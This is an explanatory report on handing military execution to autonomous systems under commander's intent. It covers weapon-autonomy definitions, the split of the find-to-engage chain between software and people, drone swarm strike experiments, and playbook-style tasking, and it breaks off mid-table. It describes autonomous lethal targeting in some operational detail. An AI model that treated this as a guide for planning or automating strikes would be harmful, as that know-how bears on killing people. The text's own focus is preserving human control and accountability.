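# Delegating Military Execution to Autonomous Systems under Commander's Intent and Human Control

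## Commander's intent, execution and what it means to delegate

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to search, carry supplies, keep watch and sometimes attack, and they leave more and more of the details to software. Delegating execution to such a system means giving it a task and limits on how to do it, while a human commander keeps control of the purpose and is accountable for the result. Most of the vocabulary comes from how officers give orders to one another, and while some of it fits machines well, some hardly applies to them.

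Suppose an army commander orders a small unarmed aircraft to watch the road between the bridge and the quarry until six in the evening and report any armoured vehicle heading for the village, so that the people there can leave before it arrives. The commander has decided why, where and for how long the aircraft flies. The software will decide the flight path, where to point the camera, and which shapes on the road count as armoured vehicles. That last choice matters because one missed vehicle would defeat the purpose of the order. Nobody has decided whether the aircraft may leave the road to follow a vehicle into the woods, or who, if anyone, may fire on what it finds.

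### Command, control and the Prussian inheritance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soldiers and robots work together, takes its distinction between command and control from Australian Defence Force doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads on that basis. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does, to ensure that the organisation implements its orders. For the aircraft over the road, deciding to protect the evacuation by keeping watch is command, and telling the aircraft to climb another hundred metres is control.

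Real armed forces fall between full centralisation, where one person makes every decision, and full decentralisation, where whoever is nearest the event decides. Under mission command, which leans towards decentralisation, the superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they decide how. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on command, list four jobs for the superior: establishing the intent, settling roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. People who describe this kind of delegation as letting go can easily forget that it includes limits and monitoring.

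Mark McCallum's *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), an article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, traces mission command to the Prussian army's response to its defeat by Napoleon. The German name, *Auftragstaktik*, means roughly "mission-type tactics". Hepworth and colleagues date its origin later, to some 150 years ago, probably because the reformers' idea took a long time to become normal practice in the army. McCallum credits mission command with the rapid German manoeuvres of the Second World War. NATO has since made it its overarching command philosophy, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all profess it, though their practice varies considerably.

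### What an intent contains, and why commanders write one

In Australian doctrine, a commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. Commanders often add constraints, limitations, assumptions and resources. The US Army replaces the method with "key tasks", which the force as a whole must complete, however it does so. In the aircraft's order, the purpose is to get the villagers out safely, the method is to watch the road and give early warning, and the end state is an empty village before any armour reaches it.

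Commanders write down their intent because plans fail. Suppose the armoured vehicle comes along a farm track that is on nobody's map, and the task mentions only the road. A human observer who knows the purpose reports the vehicle at once, while one who knows only the task has, strictly speaking, nothing to report. Either could ask if they had a working radio and a few minutes, so the intent is useful when they lack one or the other. This is the reason for the Australian position, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, that without an intent "it is not possible to exercise mission command".

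The better observer showed what is called disciplined initiative. Australian doctrine makes it a duty, so a subordinate who sits idle because the orders did not foresee the farm track has also failed. Initiative is disciplined when it stays within the commander's intent. Reporting from the farm track serves the purpose of the order. Laying an ambush there would show initiative but would not serve that purpose, and it might draw fire onto the village.

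### The execution chain

Going from noticing the vehicle to acting on it takes six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military writers usually call this sequence the kill chain, but "execution chain" is more general, since the action need not kill anyone.

The aircraft *finds* when its software flags a moving shape near the quarry. It *fixes* the shape by establishing what and where it is, precisely enough for other people to act on the report. It *tracks* the vehicle by keeping it in view and picking it up again after it passes behind trees. To *target* is to judge whether the vehicle is a lawful object of attack, whether attacking it would help the villagers, and what means to use. The right decision may well be to leave it alone and hurry the evacuation. If the commander decides to attack, a gun battery *engages*. The aircraft then looks again to *assess* whether the vehicle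 has stopped. If it has not, the work resumes from whichever step's information is out of date.

Here the machine does four of the steps and people keep two, targeting and engagement. Forces can divide the steps differently. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. Yet a typical Ukrainian or Russian attack with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

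### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

US policy classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. The definitions that most writers quote come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also sets duties and a review process for such weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

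The U.S. Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of target or a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile against those four vehicles at the quarry has therefore selected a target group, which makes the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator can instead send the missile to hit whatever armoured vehicle it meets on the road, it is autonomous, because that instruction doesn't select a specific target group.

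A semi-autonomous weapon may still carry out most steps in the chain. Its software may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to their target only after launch. The operator of such a missile relies on procedure to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

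The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these categories to popular labels. The human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one. The directive does not use these labels, and they are slightly misleading. The primer applies the directive's general definition of an autonomous weapon system to "out of the loop" weapons and contrasts supervised ones with them, but in the directive that definition covers both. "In the loop" also suggests that a person is present throughout, yet the operator of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop because they chose the target, and may be unable to call the missile back. The crew of an automatic defensive gun can switch it off, even though they are only "on the loop".

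### Why the labels fit functions better than machines

The Congressional Research Service notes that these terms depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The aircraft over the road may fly, navigate and classify vehicles for hours with nobody watching, but it is not an autonomous weapon system because it carries no weapon. The Defense Department's directive does not cover unarmed platforms.

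If the army arms the aircraft, the label depends on what its software may do with the weapon, and one airframe can have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. The U.S. Department of Defense describes the directive's purpose as setting policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous "functions in weapon systems", which is more precise than labeling the whole aircraft. Even for a single mode, examining the weapon may not reveal which label applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons technically capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous through policy alone.

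*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, recommends that anyone who calls a system autonomous or semi-autonomous also specify which component functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in operations. For the aircraft, one might specify that flight and navigation are autonomous inside a fixed area until six o'clock, that vehicle recognition is autonomous but every report goes to a person, and that there is no engagement function. This description is longer than "human in the loop" but more useful to a commander.

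### The 2026 argument over the definitions

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Defense Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Bondar and Mande think the update will matter only if it changes what counts as an autonomous weapon system. They argue that the existing test is based on function, but that people read it with a physical object in mind, such as a drone or a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target to dive on. Meanwhile, software on the network that directs these weapons has begun to merge sensor feeds, match targets to drones and work out when to strike. Once that software acts without a person, it will make the lethal decision in the network, while the safeguards cover only the munition. CSIS therefore proposes a definition that covers any agent able to select and engage targets without further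 human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

Tan accepts that the definitions have a gap but wants an update, not an overhaul, and the smaller change has some merit. A test based on who selects the target applies as readily to a program on a server as to a missile, provided the program is part of a "weapon system". That condition is the main difficulty, because the Defense Department excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A sentence confirming that targeting software can be part of a weapon system would largely resolve it. Bondar and Mande also go too far when they propose covering any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that wording, the directive would cover the unarmed aircraft's recognition software, since a report from it can lead to an artillery strike.

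### Authority, responsibility and ability

Saying that a commander "lets the machine decide" can mean that the machine is able to decide, that it has permission to decide, or that it is accountable for the decision, although a machine cannot be accountable.

Ability is a fact about the equipment that testers can establish. Authority is permission to decide and act within stated limits, which a person grants and can withdraw. A machine often has one without the other. The aircraft is able to follow a vehicle across the river, but has no authority to do so if the commander has made the river its boundary. In fog, it is still authorized to classify vehicles but is unable to. A sensible commander checks for both before delegating. Hepworth and colleagues add that the commander must also be willing to accept the risk of whatever the machine does without direction.

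The person who delegates remains responsible for the outcome. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news report on the revision of the directive, a Defense Department official gave the American position that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. The same official said that a human is "always in the loop", which is harder to reconcile with a directive that defines, and provides for the approval of, weapons that select targets without a human. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible for that decision whether or not a human is in the loop.

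Writers on the subject sometimes use "responsibility" carelessly, and readers of military documents often have to work out which meaning is intended. Hepworth and colleagues describe a commander "delegating responsibility for local execution" to a vehicle, and elsewhere insist that humans retain accountability throughout. The two statements are compatible if "responsibility" means a job to do and "accountability" means having to answer for how the job turned out.

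Commanders who delegate have always had to answer for things they did not do themselves. McCallum argues in The Forge that senior officers accept this because they have confidence in the systems that train, check and certify their subordinates. An officer who does not know every pilot still knows what a pilot must pass before flying. Whether a commander can know something comparable about a machine directly affects how much of mission command still works when the subordinate is a machine.

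### Which principles of mission command carry over to a machine

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, published by the Association of the United States Army, judged which of the US Army's principles of mission command a machine could satisfy. The doctrine's writers did not have machines in mind, and machines, Bunker observed, have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice." Six years later, Hepworth and colleagues compared the doctrine of NATO and five national armies, identified the six most common principles, and revised Bunker's verdicts on them. They left out competence, which Bunker had also rated.

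| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes (functional confidence) |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes (functionally bounded) |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Four verdicts have changed from "yes and no" to "yes". Hepworth and colleagues attribute the changes to recent advances in artificial intelligence and their review of the literature, but their argument for each one relies on a fictional scenario they wrote, in which a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The scenario can illustrate what a principle would look like in a machine, but it can't show that any machine has it, because the writers decide what the vehicle manages to do. The right-hand column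 is therefore best read as a claim about which principles make sense for machines.

Read that way, intent and orders carry over to machines. An intent gives the machine a goal and rules out some ways of reaching it. A mission order specifies a result without prescribing the steps, which is also how engineers set problems for planning software. Intent and orders carry over less well as missions become broader, so "watch this road" is much easier to express in software than "protect this village". Hepworth and colleagues concede that a broad order has implied actions and dependencies that require wider context, and that battlefield uncertainty makes the intent itself less clear.

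Risk acceptance is the only principle to which both assessments give a "yes", and that answer somewhat overstates the machine's role. Software can estimate the chance that an enemy will detect an aircraft on each of two routes, then keep to the route under a given limit. Someone still has to decide whether an hour's earlier warning is worth a one-in-ten chance of losing the aircraft. In the scenario, the commander does this by choosing among options the vehicle has assessed. The machine takes over the calculation and the job of staying under the limit. In Australian doctrine, risk acceptance also includes weighing action against inaction, which remains the commander's job.

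The "yes" for shared understanding is the weakest in the table. Hepworth and colleagues mean that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, which is reasonable. But they report that research has measured only the human side of shared understanding, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A commander therefore has no accepted way to check whether the software's model of the mission matches the order. Disciplined initiative depends on shared understanding, so it has the same problem. A machine can choose freely among permitted actions, and the qualifier "functionally bounded" limits the claim to roughly that. The human observer at the farm track, by contrast, noticed that the order had missed a case and went back to its purpose to fill the gap.

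Everyone agrees that mutual trust between an officer and an autonomous aircraft is not possible, because it has to run both ways. An officer may come to rely on the aircraft, but the aircraft does not rely on the officer and has nothing at stake if the officer lets it down. Hepworth and colleagues propose one-way confidence instead, in which the commander relies on the machine within defined bounds, based on its record. They think this can suffice for a task like the one in their scenario, provided the machine stays reliable and people keep overseeing it.

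McCallum, in The Forge, is more specific about where such confidence would come from, and takes military aviation as the model. There, engineers certify the aircraft, crews qualify through training and regular testing, and the two systems are mostly separate. A machine that learns doesn't fit neatly into either, because it is equipment that also has to be trained. McCallum proposes new authorities to approve the data used to train and test it, and repeated checks that it still performs to standard, because it may keep learning in service or meet conditions unlike those it learned in. Even then, McCallum doubts that people whose lives or careers depend on the outcome will trust the machine as they trust each other.

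## Which functions go to the machine and which stay with people

The commander of the aircraft over the road assigned four steps of the execution chain to software and two to people. Engineers call this choice function allocation. Methods for function allocation date back to the 1950s, and the best-known ones came from work on air traffic control and undersea vehicles.

### Listing what each does better

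The psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) for the US National Research Council. He and his colleagues thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer using these two lists splits a job into functions and assigns each to people or machines, whichever does it better.

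By this method, software should watch the road because it doesn't tire, and a person should judge whether to attack an armoured vehicle parked beside a clinic. Military writers still divide the work in much the same way. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) pairs human intuition and creativity with the computing power and precision of machines.

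Parts of Fitts's list are out of date. Nobody would now say that people store more information than machines. Fitts's group also assigned pattern perception to people, and that includes recognising vehicles in video. Software may do this better than a tired soldier on a clear day but worse than the same soldier in fog, so the better performer can change during a single flight. Skill is also only one reason to give someone a job. The commander keeps the decision to attack because somebody has to answer for it, and that would remain true even if software chose targets better than any officer.

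### Levels of automation

Fitts's method assigns each function to either a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), allowed the two to share a decision and graded how much of it the computer takes over. The wording here follows the version Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
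| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
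| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Level five is approval control and level six is veto control, so a person's silence blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six. From level seven upwards, the levels differ in what the computer reports to the person, which has little to do with who decides. A single number also describes the aircraft over the road poorly, because its software classifies vehicles without human approval but has no control over whether the guns fire.

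*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, an armed aircraft could have a high level of automation for pointing its camera (acquisition) and for classifying a vehicle and predicting where it will go (analysis), but a very low level for deciding to attack and for firing.

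Under this model, a designer picks a provisional level of automation for each function, then asks how it would affect people's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills. The designer also considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and changes the level if the answers are bad. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were comfortable with high automation for handling information and for low-risk decisions, but more cautious about decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

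That advice is sensible, but it can make the information functions look more harmless than they are. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two surveillance aircraft watching an archipelago when hostile ships appear and scatter. One aircraft reorders its own sensor tasks and the other combines the data and tags ships for attention, while a human mission commander decides whether to recommend a strike. The commander formally has the whole decision but in practice chooses among the ships that the software tagged, so a ship that neither aircraft looked at will not be considered.

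### The case against levels, and against substitution

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board argued that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators should work together. A system also performs many functions at once, and the right way to divide each between people and the computer may change from take-off to attack, or from a pilot to a headquarters. The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions belong to people and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, and to make the trade-offs visible.

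This is a strong objection to giving a whole vehicle one number. It is much weaker against the 2000 model, which already separates functions. The board's replacement is still a way of allocating those functions.

Dekker and Woods went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), mocking in the title the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". They objected to the assumption that a designer can transfer a task from a person to a machine without changing anything else. Before the army bought its aircraft, a soldier with binoculars watched the road. Now the soldier has new work, which includes checking alerts, learning that the software confuses tractors with armoured cars, and worrying about the battery and the radio link. The soldier also sees less ordinary traffic, and may become worse at noticing when a vehicle is out of place. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should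 focus less on dividing tasks between people and machines and more on how the two work together.

Their criticism is hard to turn into a design, and a procurement officer still has to write down what the software will do. Johnson and colleagues supplied a procedure in *Coactive Design* (2014). The designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists what each one requires. The designer then asks whether each team member, human or machine, can do the task alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute with help, or cannot do it at all. The designer also asks whether help from another member would make the work faster or more reliable, or is necessary for it to succeed. The answers show where the members depend on one another, and the interface has to support those dependencies.

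The software can classify a vehicle, for example, but not reliably, and the operator could catch some of its mistakes by looking at the picture. So the aircraft must send the picture and not just the word "tank", and the operator needs a quick way to reply that it is a tractor. Johnson and colleagues call the general requirements observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each side must be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and influence it.

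The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson worked, used this approach when it won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One victory by a skilled team can't show how much the method contributed, but the idea has also reached military requirements. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office wants software for commanding groups of drones to give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the machines are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control."

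Coactive design takes more work than a list or a scale because the designer has to examine every task under several possible arrangements. It also tends to produce teams that communicate a lot, which is a weakness when the enemy can jam their radios.

### Authority, ability and responsibility should match

None of these methods guarantees that the person assigned a function can carry it out. Flemisch and colleagues, who worked mainly on automated vehicles, proposed a check in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (2012): nobody should have more authority than their ability can support, or more responsibility than their authority and ability allow them to meet. In a military team the responsibility rests on people, so the check matters most for them.

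Suppose the operator has the authority to order the guns to stop but sees the road through a video link that runs twenty seconds late. By the time children appear on the screen, the shells have landed, so the operator is unable to use that authority in time. A faster link would help, as would a rule that the guns don't fire while the video is delayed, but giving the operator more authority would not.

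Now suppose the picture is live, but only the battery commander may stop the guns, and the operator has to find that officer first. The operator can prevent the harm but lacks the authority. Such gaps are sometimes deliberate and useful, like the river boundary set for the aircraft, but they become dangerous when the person without authority is the only one who can see what is going wrong.

If an officer must answer for a strike they could neither understand nor refuse, punishing them afterwards protects nobody and may distract an inquiry from whoever designed the arrangement. The opposite case, in which someone has access and skill but no responsibility, is easier to overlook. A technician who adjusts how confident the software must be before it flags a vehicle can change what the commander sees. If nobody has made the technician answerable for that setting, a careless change may go unnoticed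 until the aircraft misses something.

The match between a task and whoever performs it can also fail during a mission. An operator who can check one alert a minute may be unable to check ten, even though the task is the same. Flemisch and colleagues therefore describe a dynamic balance, in which control moves between person and machine as their abilities change.

### One mission, step by step

Suppose the commander of the road mission has a gun battery available and an operator is watching the aircraft's video. The table shows the execution chain for one armoured vehicle.

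| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software picks out moving shapes | Software, at a confidence threshold the commander approved before take-off | Aircraft searches the road | Operator |
| Fix | Software gives a vehicle type and position | Operator, after looking at the image | Aircraft measures the position | Operator |
| Track | Software lists the vehicles it could follow | Operator chooses one | Aircraft keeps it in view | Operator |
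| Target | Artillery officer suggests a means of attack | Commander | Staff check the surroundings and draft the order | Commander |
| Engage | Artillery officer recommends when to fire | Commander | Gun crew | Commander, operator or gun crew, until the shells are in the air |
| Assess | Software compares images from before and after | Operator judges the damage, and the commander decides whether to fire again | Aircraft looks again | Operator |

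The machine "does" four of the six steps only in a loose sense, because a person decides something in every row except the first, and a person approved the threshold used there. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for finding things, in which British, American and Australian soldiers sent drones to a location on Salisbury Plain and the software split up the area, scanned it and sent images back.

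The first row deserves the most scrutiny because the last column offers little protection there. An operator can stop the aircraft from doing something wrong, but can't catch a missed vehicle that never appears on the screen. Setting a high threshold for flagging vehicles reduces false alarms but increases misses. Missing a vehicle defeats the purpose of this mission, so the commander should accept a fairly low threshold and have someone review unflagged video periodically.

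### The Swarm Forge experiment

On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, the US military gave software a much larger share of an attack. Troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks in an experiment for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project that tests ways of fighting with AI. One drone led the other three, which carried explosives and hit their targets at almost the same time. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), a defence official said that one operator commanded the three attacking drones, which were of different types. The official did not specify whether or how the drones used AI.

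Auterion (2026), the company whose software coordinated the drones, disclosed more. It says the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, the final approach, and deconfliction (keeping the drones out of one another's way).

On the road, the decision to attack passes through an operator, an artillery officer, a commander and a gun crew, and at least three of them can stop it. At Camp Blanding, one person designated three targets and authorised three strikes, and software replaced the gun crew. This is faster but removes several people who might have noticed a mistake. In its announcement, Auterion mentions no way to call off a drone after the operator authorises the strike. The experiment also barely tested the early steps, because the targets were inflatable tanks standing in a column on a military range.

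It is unclear who chose the targets. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated them and left the details to the AI, but the narrator of the Pentagon's video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Under US policy, the weapons were semi-autonomous if the operator chose the targets and autonomous if the leader drone did. The two statements could both be true if the leader drone's camera picked out the tanks and the operator then selected among them.

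Other demonstrations of Auterion's software make that reading plausible. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, describes one on a farm in Maryland. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture of a real tank, selected five patches of pixels on it, lifted a red cover and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank with chalk charges. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, by Rozouvan, describes a US exercise in the Pacific in which an operator spotted four vehicles and designated them with the same kind of pixel lock. The drones then engaged independently.

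When an operator designates a target by pixels, the operator judges what the object is and the software tracks it. The operator's choice therefore determines what the drone attacks only if the tracking is accurate. If the software loses a tank behind a barn and picks up a lorry on the other side, the drone will attack the lorry, which nobody chose as a target.

Forces in Ukraine divide the work somewhat differently. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes software made by the company Swarmer. An operator sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in video from a reconnaissance drone, and can abort the mission. The software works out when each bomber should act. A typical group has three drones and a crew of three, so it reduces staffing less than the word "swarm" suggests. *The UK's Defence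 Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for current technology.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Swedish drone selected a target by itself, using a map that people had drawn, so people decided what to draw on the map instead of choosing the target.

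The Pentagon also wants to go in that direction. In its call for the next Swarm Forge event, the Pentagon asked for at least four drones that could complete a targeting mission autonomously from end to end, with "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). It also asked for software that could adjust its confidence thresholds and the types of object it classifies during the mission. In the road table, the threshold was the commander's only control over the first step. If it can change during the mission, someone has to decide who may change it and by how much. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had selected 25 companies to take part by June 2026.

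### Testing three divisions of labour in a simulated hospital

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared three ways of dividing work between people and machines. It examined meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, but used medical triage as the task. Seven health professionals assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a general ward or home, with too few beds and patients who got worse while they waited. Each participant sorted 16 patients alone, then a new set under each arrangement.

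In the *advice* design, the software recommended a place for each patient and the participant decided. In the *shared* design, the software took the routine patients and passed the difficult choices to the participant, who could also change which patients each of them handled. In the *autonomous* design, the software made every decision, and the participant could watch but not overrule it.

For the shared and autonomous designs, participants first answered a questionnaire about which patients to favour. The software gave each patient a score of 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four characteristics (age, profession, gender and family situation) on which the participant had stated a preference. Patients who scored at least 2.5 went to intensive care, and those who scored at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the ward. For example,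 if a participant favoured younger patients, medical workers, women and parents, a young mother who worked as a nurse and had average symptoms would score 3 and go to intensive care, while a severely ill man of seventy with none of those characteristics would score 2 and go to the ward.

The participants had thus shaped the outcomes considerably, but none of them experienced the questionnaire as a form of control. They felt in control when they could affect a decision immediately. All of them were uncomfortable with the autonomous design, and they felt least responsible for the patients when using it. Their average agreement that they felt responsible was 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 with shared work. That difference is small for so few participants, and one of them missed the shared design because of a technical fault.

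The shared design is the most instructive for military teams. Participants liked its speed and the power to overrule the software. But most of them struggled to keep an overview, because they felt they had to watch the software's patients as well as their own. Every bed the software filled was one they could no longer use. Monitoring the software was the kind of new work that Dekker and Woods had warned about. The participants' authority also exceeded their ability, because a person who has lost track of the beds can't overrule the software wisely.

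Even the advice design gave people less control than they thought. Many participants took disagreement with a recommendation as a sign to change their mind, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best." The recommendations actually came from ten non-experts, who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds. The software's explanations might have helped, but participants rarely read them because they felt they had no time.

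Their preferred design is less certain. Van der Waa and colleagues write in different passages that three of the seven participants preferred the advice design, that five ranked it first, and that all seven preferred it. All seven also tried the designs in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. They may have disliked the autonomous design mostly because it had no override, since the one participant who favoured it did so on condition that one be added. An operator-supervised weapon has an override by definition. The study measured how participants felt about the decisions, not whether more patients survived.

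### Who leads the team

In all these arrangements a person is in charge of the machine, at least formally. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that the reverse is more likely in future. In a *centaur* team, a term from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a person directs machines. In a *minotaur* team, people work under the control or supervision of AI. Fitts's method could produce minotaur teams without anyone intending it. If software becomes better at planning while people remain better at climbing stairs and searching houses, assigning each function to whichever is better at it puts the software in charge.

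Soldiers may not want to serve in teams directed by machines. Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed American officer cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machines gave direction. This suggests that young officers will not accept any arrangement just because they grew up with computers. The preference may not be fixed, however. Lushenko said in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare, in which machines direct humans.

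Lushenko also studied more senior officers in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), using an October 2023 conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary independently, so the researcher can isolate the effect of each feature. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a similar experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI. The method suits this subject because someone who objects to a machine-led team may be objecting to the kind of mission they imagine it doing.

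Surveys of this sort show which teams officers would accept. This matters because soldiers who distrust a system may refuse to use it or work around it. But the surveys can't show which division of labour leads to fewer mistakes. Henschke made a related point in the podcast, distinguishing whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust.

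## Turning commander's intent into machine tasks

Once a commander has decided which functions to give to software, the order still has to reach the software in a form it can execute. Officers fill in what an order leaves unsaid almost without noticing, because someone told to watch a road to protect a village already knows a good deal about roads and villages. Software has only the knowledge that its designers or training gave it, and each step between the commander's words and the aircraft's movements can lose part of the meaning.

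### One order, step by step

Adding distances to the road mission helps show what can go wrong. The order is to watch the road between the bridge and the quarry until six and report any armoured vehicle heading for the village, so that the people there can leave. Suppose the quarry is 15 kilometres from the village by road and the bridge 5. Armoured vehicles come from the quarry end at 30 kilometres an hour, and the villagers need 20 minutes to get out. The commander now has two small aircraft at the village, which take turns because their batteries run down. Each flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees only the stretch of road beneath it.

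*Interpretation* turns the words into things the software can represent. The road becomes a line on a map, "armoured vehicle" becomes a few of the classes the recognition software can tell apart, and "heading for the village" becomes a direction of travel. The farm track is lost at this step because the map doesn't show it. The purpose is often lost too, because the aircraft has no command for "so that the people there can leave".

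The software then breaks the order down into tasks, such as flying to the road, searching it, classifying whatever moves and sending a report. A human observer would add tasks not stated in the order, such as finding out who in the village is waiting for the warning, but software adds them only if its model of the job includes them.

*Assignment* means deciding which aircraft does what, and when. If the second aircraft takes off only after the first has landed, the schedule leaves a gap. A vehicle that passes the quarry just as the first aircraft turns for home would not meet the second until the bridge, ten minutes from the village.

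*Checking* compares the plan with what the aircraft can do and with the commander's limits on area, time and targets. It might catch a route that is too long for the battery, but it will miss the gap in the schedule unless somebody has entered the 20 minutes into the software.

In a *read-back*, the software repeats its version of the order to the commander, much as a pilot repeats a clearance to air traffic control. Repeating the commander's exact words shows only that the software received them. A description of the plan is more useful, but a commander who receives three pages of waypoints may approve them without noticing where the plan departs from the intent.

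During *execution*, the commander can lose track of how much of the work is done. For example, the aircraft may log a report as sent when nobody in the village has received it.

*Replanning* can lead software to pursue a task at the expense of its purpose. If fog covers the quarry, the software may move its search to the clear stretch near the bridge, where it can inspect more road per hour, even though this cuts the warning time to ten minutes.

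### Playbooks

One way to preserve more of the commander's intent is for people and software to agree on the tasks beforehand. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* models the control of uncrewed military vehicles on delegation between people. The supervisor can give loose guidance or detailed instructions, as long as both sides share a language for tasks, goals and constraints. Miller lists five things a supervisor can give in that language, each of which places its own duty on the subordinate.

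| The supervisor gives | On the road mission | The subordinate must |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get a warning to the village 20 minutes ahead of any armour | Achieve it by any means available, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly to the quarry, circle, report vehicles | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
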